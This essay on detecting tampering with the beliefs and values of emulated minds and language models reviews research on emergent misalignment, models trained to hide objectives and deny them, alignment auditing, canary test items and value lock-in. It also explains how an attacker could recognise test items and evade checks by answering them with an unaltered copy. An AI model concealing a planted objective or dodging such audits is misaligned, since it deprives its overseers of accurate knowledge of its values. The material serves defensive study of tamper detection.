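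Hume allowed that a desire can be unreasonable if it rests on a false belief. If Ruth helps the company because she thinks it will house more families, someone can check whether it will, but if she simply wants it to prosper, there is no belief to test. Many philosophers think, unlike Hume, that some aims are irrational whatever a person believes, but few would call it irrational to prefer one employer to another.

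Ruth's old loyalty is still connected to the rest of her mind. She remembers why she was loyal to the charity, but has no similar reasons for favouring the company. It now seems odd to her that she twice turned down the company's job offers. She still values gratitude and keeping promises, both of which count in the charity's favour. She may also feel a pang when she walks past the old flat, unless the attacker has changed her emotional responses too.

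This is more like the gap Tom finds when he can't name his brother than a strict contradiction, because people can stop caring about something they once had good reason to care about. Ruth has a strong loyalty and can't say where it came from.

The attacker could fill the gap by making Ruth believe that the charity's director stole from the tenants. That would explain her change of loyalty, and even her sense of gratitude could stay as it was. But bank records and tenants can contradict this belief, so the attacker would face all the difficulties of planting a fact. Leaving the gap may be safer, because Ruth might fill it herself, as people did in the choice blindness experiments when they defended moral attitudes they had just rejected.

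### Is there a value system to contradict?

A checker can look for contradictions among Ruth's values only if those values form some sort of system. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have one. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them choose. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average value μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

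P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 50% when the two averages are equal. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the closer those choices are to a single ranking. It predicted larger models' choices better. In the largest, the share of sampled groups of three that formed a cycle fell below 1%. A cycle means the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

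Cycles could expose a crude change of values. Suppose an attacker reverses one choice in a consistent ranking of 500 outcomes, so that the model picks the 200th over the 100th. Each of the 99 outcomes between them then forms a cycle with those two. There are 20.7 million possible groups of three, and a model with a natural cycle rate of 0.5% would already have about 100,000 cycles, so 99 more would barely change the total. But all 99 contain the same pair, whereas an average pair would appear in only two or three of the natural cycles, so a checker who counted the cycles containing each pair might notice. An attacker who moved one outcome up the ranking in every comparison would leave no cycles.

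Other studies found less order in models' preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose the male athlete over the male executive and the executive over the old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking could not explain such patterns. A mixture of rankings predicted the choices better for several models, though one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B. If a model already switches between rankings, as David Lewis switched between his beliefs about Nassau Street, a ranking added by an attacker may look like another of the model's own.

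The order of the options can also matter. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on twelve sets of moral questions each, and only 36 of the 60 results fitted a consistent ranking of moral principles. When the researchers grouped the questions by how serious the wrongdoing was, 8 of 30 groups passed or failed the same test depending only on the order of the options.

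A model's choices between outcomes may also have little to do with how hard it works for them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings that predicted 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation was the best. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, their work won 76.8% of comparisons. So it isn't a sign of tampering if an edited model says it prefers one outcome but works just as hard for another, because unedited models do the same.

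Mazeika and colleagues also asked how models rated futures in which their own preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the lower it rated reversals of its strong preferences. They found no evidence that models resist such changes. Still, the result suggests another difference between facts and values. If Tom finds out that someone planted his belief in a brother, he has every reason to drop it. Ruth may still want the company to succeed after she learns that someone changed her loyalty, and restoring her old loyalty would work against that. She would welcome the repair only if she had some other value, such as wanting her loyalties to be her own.

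### A narrow lesson that spreads

Edits to facts often fail to reach the beliefs that depend on them, but some changes to values spread much further than intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of harmful answers in this experiment as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, which suggests that the model had learned something from the apparent intention behind the code.

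The effect, known as emergent misalignment, doesn't depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made the model misaligned on 44 general questions, and the correct answers did not. When someone needed money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

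Wang and colleagues traced much of this to a feature in the model's activations that they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the altered models suppressed them. The model seems to have had this persona before the training, and adopting it in general may be easier than learning to give bad advice only about cars. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* supports this explanation, finding that the general change is more stable and efficient than the narrow one. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict the effect, so an attacker might not foresee it either.

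Measured rates vary widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0% to 40.7% in Llama 3.3 70B after training on risky financial advice. In Nadaf's tests on a 14-billion-weight model, insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% and the harmless framing 4.5% to 8.0%, so Nadaf did not find the contrast that Betley and colleagues had found. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which kinds they showed, so a checker who looked at only one kind could miss a change that was obvious in another.

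### Side effects and inconsistencies

A model that recommends bank robbery might be consistently wicked, and might even describe itself that way. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) had GPT-4.1 models rate themselves from 0 (good, harmless and so on) to 1 (evil, harmful). The average was 0.04 before training on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, 0.53 afterwards, and 0.19 once further training had partly corrected the models. Across 15 models, these ratings correlated with measured harmfulness at 0.79.

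People notice such a model because they already know that robbing banks is wrong. That knowledge wouldn't help with Ruth, since plenty of decent people work for property companies. To see that her loyalty had changed, a checker would need to know what she valued before, perhaps from old letters or from values recorded in advance as test items.

Emergent misalignment also produces inconsistency, because the altered model usually gives harmful answers only some of the time. If every question had a 20% chance of getting a harmful answer, two answers to the same question would conflict in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases. A checker could notice this without judging which answer was better. This may partly explain why Graham and colleagues found their model trained on insecure code so inconsistent.

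An attacker can try to prevent the spread. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models trained with a penalty for behaving differently outside the chosen subject. They gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. An attacker can also try to reverse the spread afterwards. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, but that might also remove the value the attacker wanted to keep. When Nadaf blocked the activations that carried the spread, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model no longer learned the narrow behaviour either. The effect may also be harder to reverse than it appears. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, largely because they differed in length from the bad ones.

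### Can investigators find a hidden loyalty?

Emergent misalignment is conspicuous because the new values are so bad, but investigators have also looked for subtler ones. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its developers scored it and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams that didn't know the objective found it. An automated investigator later solved the same challenge. In the example in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, it examined the model's internal features, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to it.

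Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such puzzles. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and then trained it not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The table shows how often at least one guess was right.

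| What the investigator had besides ordinary conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries of the model's behaviour in many test scenarios | 30.9% |
| Many replies whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Many messages the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

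The most useful evidence was often information that leaked from the model's training. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this through conversation. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models less strongly trained against confessing.

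Models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it were also easier to expose than those that had learned it from example conversations. The average success rate was lowest, at 22.2%, for models trained on examples and then most strongly trained not to confess. An attacker who changes a value through example conversations may therefore leave less for an investigator to find than one who uses thousands of documents describing it.

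Some models came close to a contradiction among their values because they were sceptical of regulation only when it concerned AI. In one group of these, plain conversation revealed this in 1 of 16 runs, and a tool for reading internal features raised that to 8. Applying a principle everywhere except in one place is a double standard, and a checker can look for one by changing the names. For example, Ruth could read about two unnamed organisations that want the same building and say which should have it. If she sides with the charity until she learns which is which, her loyalty conflicts with her principles. But ordinary loyalty causes the same kind of conflict, as when people make an exception for their sister, which most would.

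We can infer little from these success rates about how often the investigator would accuse a model falsely, because every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour. The investigator also had to submit ten guesses, so it would presumably have submitted ten about a model with nothing to hide. The tool that steers models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

Developers can also compare a model with its earlier version. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* does this by isolating the main direction in which the weights changed. The comparison can reveal a new disposition even if it is consistent with everything else in the model.

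### Tampering or a change of heart?

People often sincerely change their values, as when they leave a church, stop eating meat or fall out with an employer. Developers also change models' values on purpose. Mazeika and colleagues propose rewriting a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly. An attacker could use the same technique to give a model different preferences, and the changes to the model might look much the same.

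A sincere change usually has a history. Someone who has lost faith in a charity can describe the meeting where the doubts began, the argument with a colleague and the months of hesitation. If Ruth has no such history, that is some evidence of tampering, but it may be weak. Suppose that each year 200 of every 10,000 emulated employees sincerely change their loyalties, and an attacker changes the loyalties of one more. If 10% of sincere changes and 90% of the attacker's changes lack a history, a missing history raises the chance of tampering from 0.5% to 4.3%. People sometimes change because they fall in love or become depressed, and can't give a reason afterwards. An attacker can also plant a history, but then has more false memories to keep consistent.

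A checker can test Ruth's story if someone has kept an earlier copy of her. Suppose she says she changed sides after reading a report on the charity's finances. The checker could show the copy the same report in a thousand separate runs. Her account is believable if the copy changes sides in 600 of them, but if it does so in only two, something else probably changed her mind. The test works best for sudden conversions. If Ruth says instead that ten years of small disappointments wore away her loyalty, the checker would have to put the copy through those ten years.

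## Can a mind be built so that tampering shows?

GPT-J's designers didn't plan for someone editing the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and nothing in Tom's life prepared him for a surgeon who could rewrite his memories. A designer who expected such attacks could store each important belief several times, record the reasons for every belief, or add beliefs whose only purpose is to reveal tampering.

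### Five copies of one belief

Redundant encoding means storing the same belief or value in several separate forms, so that altering one leaves a mismatch. Engineers worked out the mathematics for sending messages over noisy lines. They accept only certain strings of symbols as valid, and a code's minimum distance d is the smallest number of positions in which two valid strings differ. Changing fewer than d symbols can't turn one valid string into another, so a receiver can detect up to d − 1 altered symbols. A receiver can instead correct up to

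⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

of them, which is half of d − 1, rounded down. With so few changes, the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other valid string.

Suppose a mind stores the location of the Eiffel Tower five times. "Paris" written five times and "Rome" written five times differ in all five positions, so the distance d between them is 5. Comparing the copies detects changes to as many as four of them, and a majority vote can correct as many as two. If an attacker changes three copies to "Rome", the copies still disagree, but the vote picks "Rome". If the attacker changes all five, the copies agree and the comparison detects nothing.

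Plain copies use a lot of space for the protection they provide. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a more efficient method, a Reed–Solomon code, which also protects data on compact discs. To prove who owned a language model, they hid an eight-character signature in its answers to 192 ordinary questions, each with two acceptable answers. The model already gave the required answer to about half the questions, and they edited it to change the rest. The code turns the signature's 8 symbols into 24, with a minimum distance of 17, so it can detect 16 altered symbols or correct 8. Five plain copies of the signature would take 40 symbols and be guaranteed to correct only 2.

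If e symbols are wrong and r are missing because the model refused or gave an unclear answer, the owner can recover the signature as long as

2e + r ≤ 16

In tests on three models, Hong and colleagues recovered the signature every time, even after further training, merging with another model, or removing a fifth of the weights. They designed the signature to survive changes rather than reveal them, but an owner who has recovered it can work out all 192 original answers and see which ones have changed. An edit to the model's belief about where the Eiffel Tower is might not change any of those answers.

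### Copies with a common weakness

Extra copies help only if an attacker who reaches one may fail to reach the others. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking into each of the five stores that hold Tom's copies. If opening one store doesn't help with the next, the attacker alters all five 3% of the time and leaves a mismatch 94% of the time. If a single password opens every store, the attacker alters all five 50% of the time and never leaves a mismatch.

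Even with separate locks, the attacker alters three or four copies in 47% of attempts. A mind that settled mismatches by automatic vote would then overwrite its remaining true copies. Raising an alarm and leaving the copies alone would be safer.

Separate locks don't help if one process writes all the copies. When Tom learns something new, some part of his mind has to update all five copies, and an attacker can give that part a false report. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) seems to do something similar in language models, since beliefs planted with English documents also appeared in Russian and Korean. A designer could require separate evidence for each copy, but then Tom might have to hear five times that his office had moved to update them all.

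Neural networks already contain redundancy that nobody designed. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) cites a compression method that reduced an image classifier's storage by a factor of 49 while lowering its accuracy by only 0.33%. But this redundancy tends to hide changes. If a network works almost as well after that much compression, it may also work almost as well after an attacker has altered it, and no part of it compares the spare capacity with the rest. If a second route to the old fact survives, an edit may override it, as ROME's oversized signals seem to do. Natural copies of a fact are also unreliable, because the reversal curse can leave even an unedited model able to recall the fact in only one direction.

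### Programs that test themselves

In 1990, the computer scientists Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to test and repair certain programs using mainly the programs' own answers. Warmbrand (2003) summarises their results in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* and explains that the user can choose how small to make the chance of error.

Take a program P that should multiply a number by 7 and give the remainder after dividing by 101. If all sums are also reduced to remainders, the correct function f satisfies

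f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

The tester checks whether P satisfies this equation on many random pairs of numbers. If it nearly always does, P must agree with some function of this kind on nearly all inputs.

Suppose an attacker changes only P(20), from 39 to 50. Random tests will probably miss the change, but the corrector can still recover the right value from the program's other answers. To find f(20), it picks a random number r and computes P(20 + r) − P(r). With r = 33, this gives 68 − 29 = 39, which is correct. If P is wrong on 10% of inputs, each attempt fails at most 20% of the time, because it relies on two random inputs. The majority answer from eleven attempts is then right about 99% of the time.

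This works because the rest of the program determines the edited answer many times over. Some of a mind's knowledge is similar. If Tom knows how far the Eiffel Tower is from several other landmarks, he can work out where it stands. But most beliefs can't be calculated from others this way. For example, Tom couldn't work out whether he has a brother from any set of facts about his neighbours.

A thorough attacker could also replace the whole program with one that multiplies by 8. The new program would satisfy the equation for every pair, just as a fully consistent set of false beliefs would pass a coherence check. To rule this out, the tester needs at least one answer from a source other than the program, such as f(1) = 7.

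### Beliefs that keep their reasons

*A Truth Maintenance System* (1979), by the computer scientist Jon Doyle, describes a program that stores each belief with its justifications. The program keeps a belief only while at least one of its justifications is valid, so removing a premise also removes every belief that has no other support. When the program finds a contradiction, it traces the justifications back to the assumptions that caused it and retracts one of them.

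If Tom's mind worked like this, a checker could easily find a planted belief with no justification by listing every belief that lacks one and asking where each came from. To avoid detection, the surgeon would have to plant a justification too, and then a justification for that, until the chain ended in something that needs no further reason, such as a memory of a conversation. The checker could then look for evidence that the conversation happened.

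But the same record would be very useful to the surgeon. It lists which beliefs depend on which, so it shows which other beliefs an edit would affect. The program even makes many of the repairs, because it automatically drops beliefs that relied on a premise the surgeon has removed. If the surgeon deletes the memories that support "I am an only child" and plants one good premise for the brother, the program may make the remaining changes itself.

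People don't store their beliefs this way. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that we rarely keep track of our reasons, and that doing so would clutter our minds. Most of us know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering who told us. An emulation of a human brain would therefore begin with a huge number of beliefs with no recorded reasons, and an implanted one might not stand out. A record kept from the day of the scan would cover only what the emulation learned afterwards.

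### Canary beliefs

A canary belief, named after the birds miners carried to warn them of poisonous gas, is kept only so that an unexpected change in it will signal tampering. For this to work, tampering must disturb the belief, ordinary learning must leave it unchanged, and an attacker must be unable to identify it.

Suppose a mind has 50 canaries. Tampering disturbs each with probability 5%, ordinary learning between two checks disturbs each with probability 0.2%, and all these chances are independent. The probability that at least one changes is

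1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% after tampering, and 1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 10% after learning alone

The checker can reduce false alarms by waiting for two or three canaries to change before raising an alarm. The last column of the table assumes that someone has tampered with the mind before one in every 1,000 checks.

| Canaries that must change | Tampering detected | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
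| At least 1 | 92% | 10% | 1% |
| At least 2 | 72% | 0.5% | 14% |
| At least 3 | 46% | 0.015% | 76% |

These results depend heavily on independence. If Tom takes up chemistry, all his canaries about minerals may change in the same month.

Whether canaries reveal an edit also depends on how widely the edit disturbs the mind. Suppose an edit affects only the nearest 1,000 of a million beliefs. Fifty canaries scattered at random would have a 5% chance of including at least one of those beliefs, and it would take about 3,000 canaries to raise that chance to 95%. An edit that changes nothing but its target disturbs no canaries.

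Current edits are not that precise. The best evidence that canaries could work is that planting a single fact made Sutradhar and Roger's models more likely to accept orrenite and other invented things as real. But legitimate training might have the same effect, so questions about invented things may fail the second requirement.

### Test items for neural networks

Researchers have built something very similar to canaries for image classifiers. He and colleagues considered a customer who uploads a network to a cloud company and afterwards can only send it pictures and read its answers. The customer prepares a few pictures in advance, called sensitive samples, whose answers are likely to change if anyone alters the weights. To make one, the customer starts with an ordinary picture x and adjusts it slightly to increase

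‖∂f(W, x) / ∂W‖²

Here f is the network's output and W is a set of its weights, so this measures how strongly small changes to those weights affect the output. The customer records the original network's answers and later checks whether the cloud's answers match.

In one test, an attacker had altered a face recogniser to identify anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same man. One sensitive sample revealed the alteration 94.1% of the time, and three always revealed it. In another test, the attacker had made a network misread stop signs as speed limit signs. One sensitive sample caught this 97.9% of the time, compared with less than 5% for an ordinary picture. There were no false alarms, because an untouched network always gives the same answers.

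These samples meet the first requirement but not the second, because they can't distinguish an attack from a legitimate update. That is acceptable for a network that should never change, but the samples would be useless for an emulated person who learns something every day. A later method, *PublicCheck* (2022), also needs only a handful of questions, and one of its test pictures detected more than 88% of attacks on a network that recognised 100 kinds of object.

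The third requirement conflicts with the first. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, proved that test items which are more sensitive to tampering than ordinary inputs must also be easier to recognise. Let Δ be the difference between how often tampering changes the answer to a test item and how often it changes the answer to an ordinary input. An attacker can then sort test items from ordinary inputs with an accuracy of at least

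(1 + Δ) / 2

where each group counts equally and guessing would score 50%. The reason is simple. An attacker who has both the original model and an altered one can compare their answers to each question, and the ones whose answers differ are more likely to be test items. The attacker can then let the original model answer those questions and the altered model answer everyone else's. Someone running an emulation of Tom could do the same by keeping an unedited Tom to meet the inspectors.

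If tampering changed 45% of test items and 5% of ordinary ones, the attacker could tell which were which at least 70% of the time. If it changed 5% of canaries and 1% of ordinary beliefs, the theorem guarantees only 52%, barely better than guessing. So a designer might do better with thousands of slightly sensitive canaries than with a few very sensitive ones. But the theorem gives only a minimum. When Hoque and colleagues examined five published methods, including sensitive samples and *PublicCheck*, they found the test items much easier to recognise than the theorem's minimum, largely because the way researchers had made them left traces. Against an attacker who knew the method, all five worked less well than ordinary pictures. The researchers then designed test items that were harder to recognise, but these were hardly more sensitive than ordinary pictures.

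The safest canaries may therefore be ordinary beliefs. An outsider could choose 3,000 of Tom's beliefs at random, write down his answers and keep the list. Nothing in Tom's mind would mark these beliefs, so even an attacker who could read all of it couldn't tell which ones were on the list. Tom wouldn't know either, so he couldn't run the test himself.

Fragile watermarks, another relative of canaries, are hidden marks designed to break when someone edits whatever carries them. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, put two marks in the text a language model writes, one that survives editing and one that doesn't. If both are present, the text is intact, and if only the durable mark remains, the text came from the model but someone changed it. The scheme detects changes to the model's writing, not to its weights.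 A fragile mark in the weights would have the same problem as sensitive samples, since any training, including an honest update, could break it.

### Has anyone tried canaries for values?

The closest experiment is probably in Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), although it didn't involve an attacker trying to avoid detection. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether a model would take more resources than its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question came in six wordings. A third set contained 35 harmful requests.

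Kaplan first measured how much the results varied when nothing had changed. Two sets of answers from the same model typically differed by about three percentage points on self-interest. Because of this variation, the test could reliably detect only shifts of at least 2.8 times the standard error, which meant about 3 points in the best conditions and up to 11 in others. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions.

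To change the models' values, Kaplan trained them on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that were subtly harmful. Training on correct advice alone hardly changed the self-interest answers of Qwen3.5-9B, which were acceptable 95.6% of the time before training and 96.6% afterwards. Training on harmful advice lowered the figure to 84.5%. On this measure, at least, the questions met the second requirement as well as the first.

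But Qwen can reason before it answers, and this hid most of the change. The table shows how many percentage points its self-interest score moved, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

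A checker who tested the 75% model only with reasoning on would have concluded that it hadn't been changed. Kaplan found that its reasoning was about as acceptable as its answers, so the model wasn't hiding unacceptable reasoning behind acceptable answers. Even filling the reasoning space with meaningless text seemed to hide part of the change. A check of a mind's values should therefore include some answers given immediately and others given after reasoning.

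Kaplan's questions are also easy to recognise as tests. He found no sign that this affected the results but couldn't rule it out. The effects of bad medical advice spread widely, but an attacker who changed only Ruth's loyalty to the housing charity might not affect how she answers general questions about self-interest. Larger sets of questions exist. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025), for example, uses 10,000 one-line prompts, half safe and half unsafe, to measure whether further training has weakened a model's safeguards. But nobody seems to have tested value canaries against an attacker who was looking for them.

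### Hashes and stored copies

A file that should never change can be protected much more simply, with a signed hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. With a good hash function, changing even one connection strength in Tom's file would almost certainly give a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file with the same hash. If the clinic that made the file signs the hash with a secret key, anyone can check the signature, which only the clinic can produce. This method detects a very local edit as reliably as a clumsy one, and an attacker can't evade it by making the planted belief consistent with the others.

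However, a hash can't distinguish a planted belief from a change caused by ordinary experience. Tom's file changes with everything he experiences, so it stops matching the original hash moments after someone switches him on. The clinic could sign a new hash every night and keep a log of who had access in between. If the log shows only ordinary experience between two signatures, a new belief that he has a brother needs explaining. This narrows down when the belief appeared but doesn't show whether it was legitimate, and it fails if the attacker has stolen the key or can falsify the log.

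The checker also has to know that the file it hashed is the one running. Zecheng He and colleagues used sensitive samples because a dishonest cloud company could report the hash of the customer's network while running a different one. An emulation that calculated its own hash would have the same problem, since whoever altered its beliefs could also alter the result it thinks it got. Some chips contain protected areas that can certify which program they are running, but then everyone has to trust the chip's maker.

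A checker can learn more from a stored copy than from a hash, by seeing what changed and asking both versions the same questions. The checker may also be able to ignore some honest changes. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared the activations of original and retrained models on 10 to 30 prompts, using a sparse autoencoder to discard differences in style. In the main tests, on a model with half a billion weights, this method perfectly separated models whose training data included 1% harmful medical advice from models trained only on good advice. Harmful answers didn't appear in the models' text until the share of harmful advice reached 7.5%. The method did not flag models trained on a harmless legal persona or on random text.

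This comes closer than a hash to detecting bad changes without reacting to legitimate ones. But Parekh tested only four models, all with about 2 billion weights or fewer, and the method worked less well on one of them. It recognised training on harmful advice, but a false fact can look harmless, so a model trained to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might pass as easily as one trained to talk like a lawyer.

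Stored copies also create risks. A stored copy of Tom contains everything he knows, and an attacker who stole it could practise editing it in private until an edit passed every test. If someone ran the copy to answer a checker's questions, it might object to being switched off afterwards.

### Protecting values for good

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman considered much longer periods in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that advanced AI would allow complex values to be stored digitally, that error correction could preserve them accurately for a very long time, and that copies in many places would protect them from local disasters. An institution built this way could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could change its values.

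Keeping several copies of a set of values can make accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage every year. A single copy would almost certainly not survive 1,000 years intact. With five copies in different places, repaired by majority vote each year, the values are lost only if at least three copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 1 in 100,000 a year, or 1% over 1,000 years. With nine copies, the chance of loss over 1,000 years is about 1 in 80,000. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who reaches every copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat this kind of intelligent action as an exception.

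It also assumes that somebody can write the values down. If a mind kept them in a separate file, a designer could copy and protect that file. In a language model or a human brain, values are mixed up with everything else. Ruth's loyalty to the charity depends on what she remembers about the flat, how she feels about gratitude and what she thinks the charity does. A designer could preserve her loyalty exactly by freezing all of this, but then she couldn't learn anything relevant to it.

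Error correction also needs a definition of error. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* points out that if each part of a circuit has an error rate below a certain threshold, moderate extra work can make the circuit's errors as rare as anyone wants. It suggests that an AI that designed itself could use this to avoid mistakes, but adds that it is hard to say what counts as an error for a mind like ours.

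For values, this can be a serious problem. Suppose a system had stored a copy of the values of a decent, well-read man of 1750 who saw nothing wrong with slavery, in order to protect them from tampering. Thirty years later, he talks to people who have escaped slavery and changes his mind. The system compares his values with the stored copy, finds a large difference, and restores the old ones. It has reversed a moral improvement because it counts any such difference as an error.

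Raising an alarm instead of restoring the old values would avoid the worst of this. The man could explain what changed his mind, and a checker could test his account on an earlier copy, as with Ruth. But someone still has to decide which changes to allow. If the earlier copy decides, it may reject any change it can't yet understand. If the changed man decides, he will approve of his new values, just as Ruth would approve of hers after the attack. An attacker can also exploit any approved way of changing a mind's values, for instance by arranging for Ruth to meet only people with grievances against the charity.

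The timing of the protection also matters. If the property company changes Ruth's loyalty on Monday and the charity installs its safeguards on Tuesday, the five copies, the canaries and the signed hash will all record her loyalty to the company. If she later remembers the flat and begins to doubt that loyalty, the safeguards will flag her doubts as tampering.
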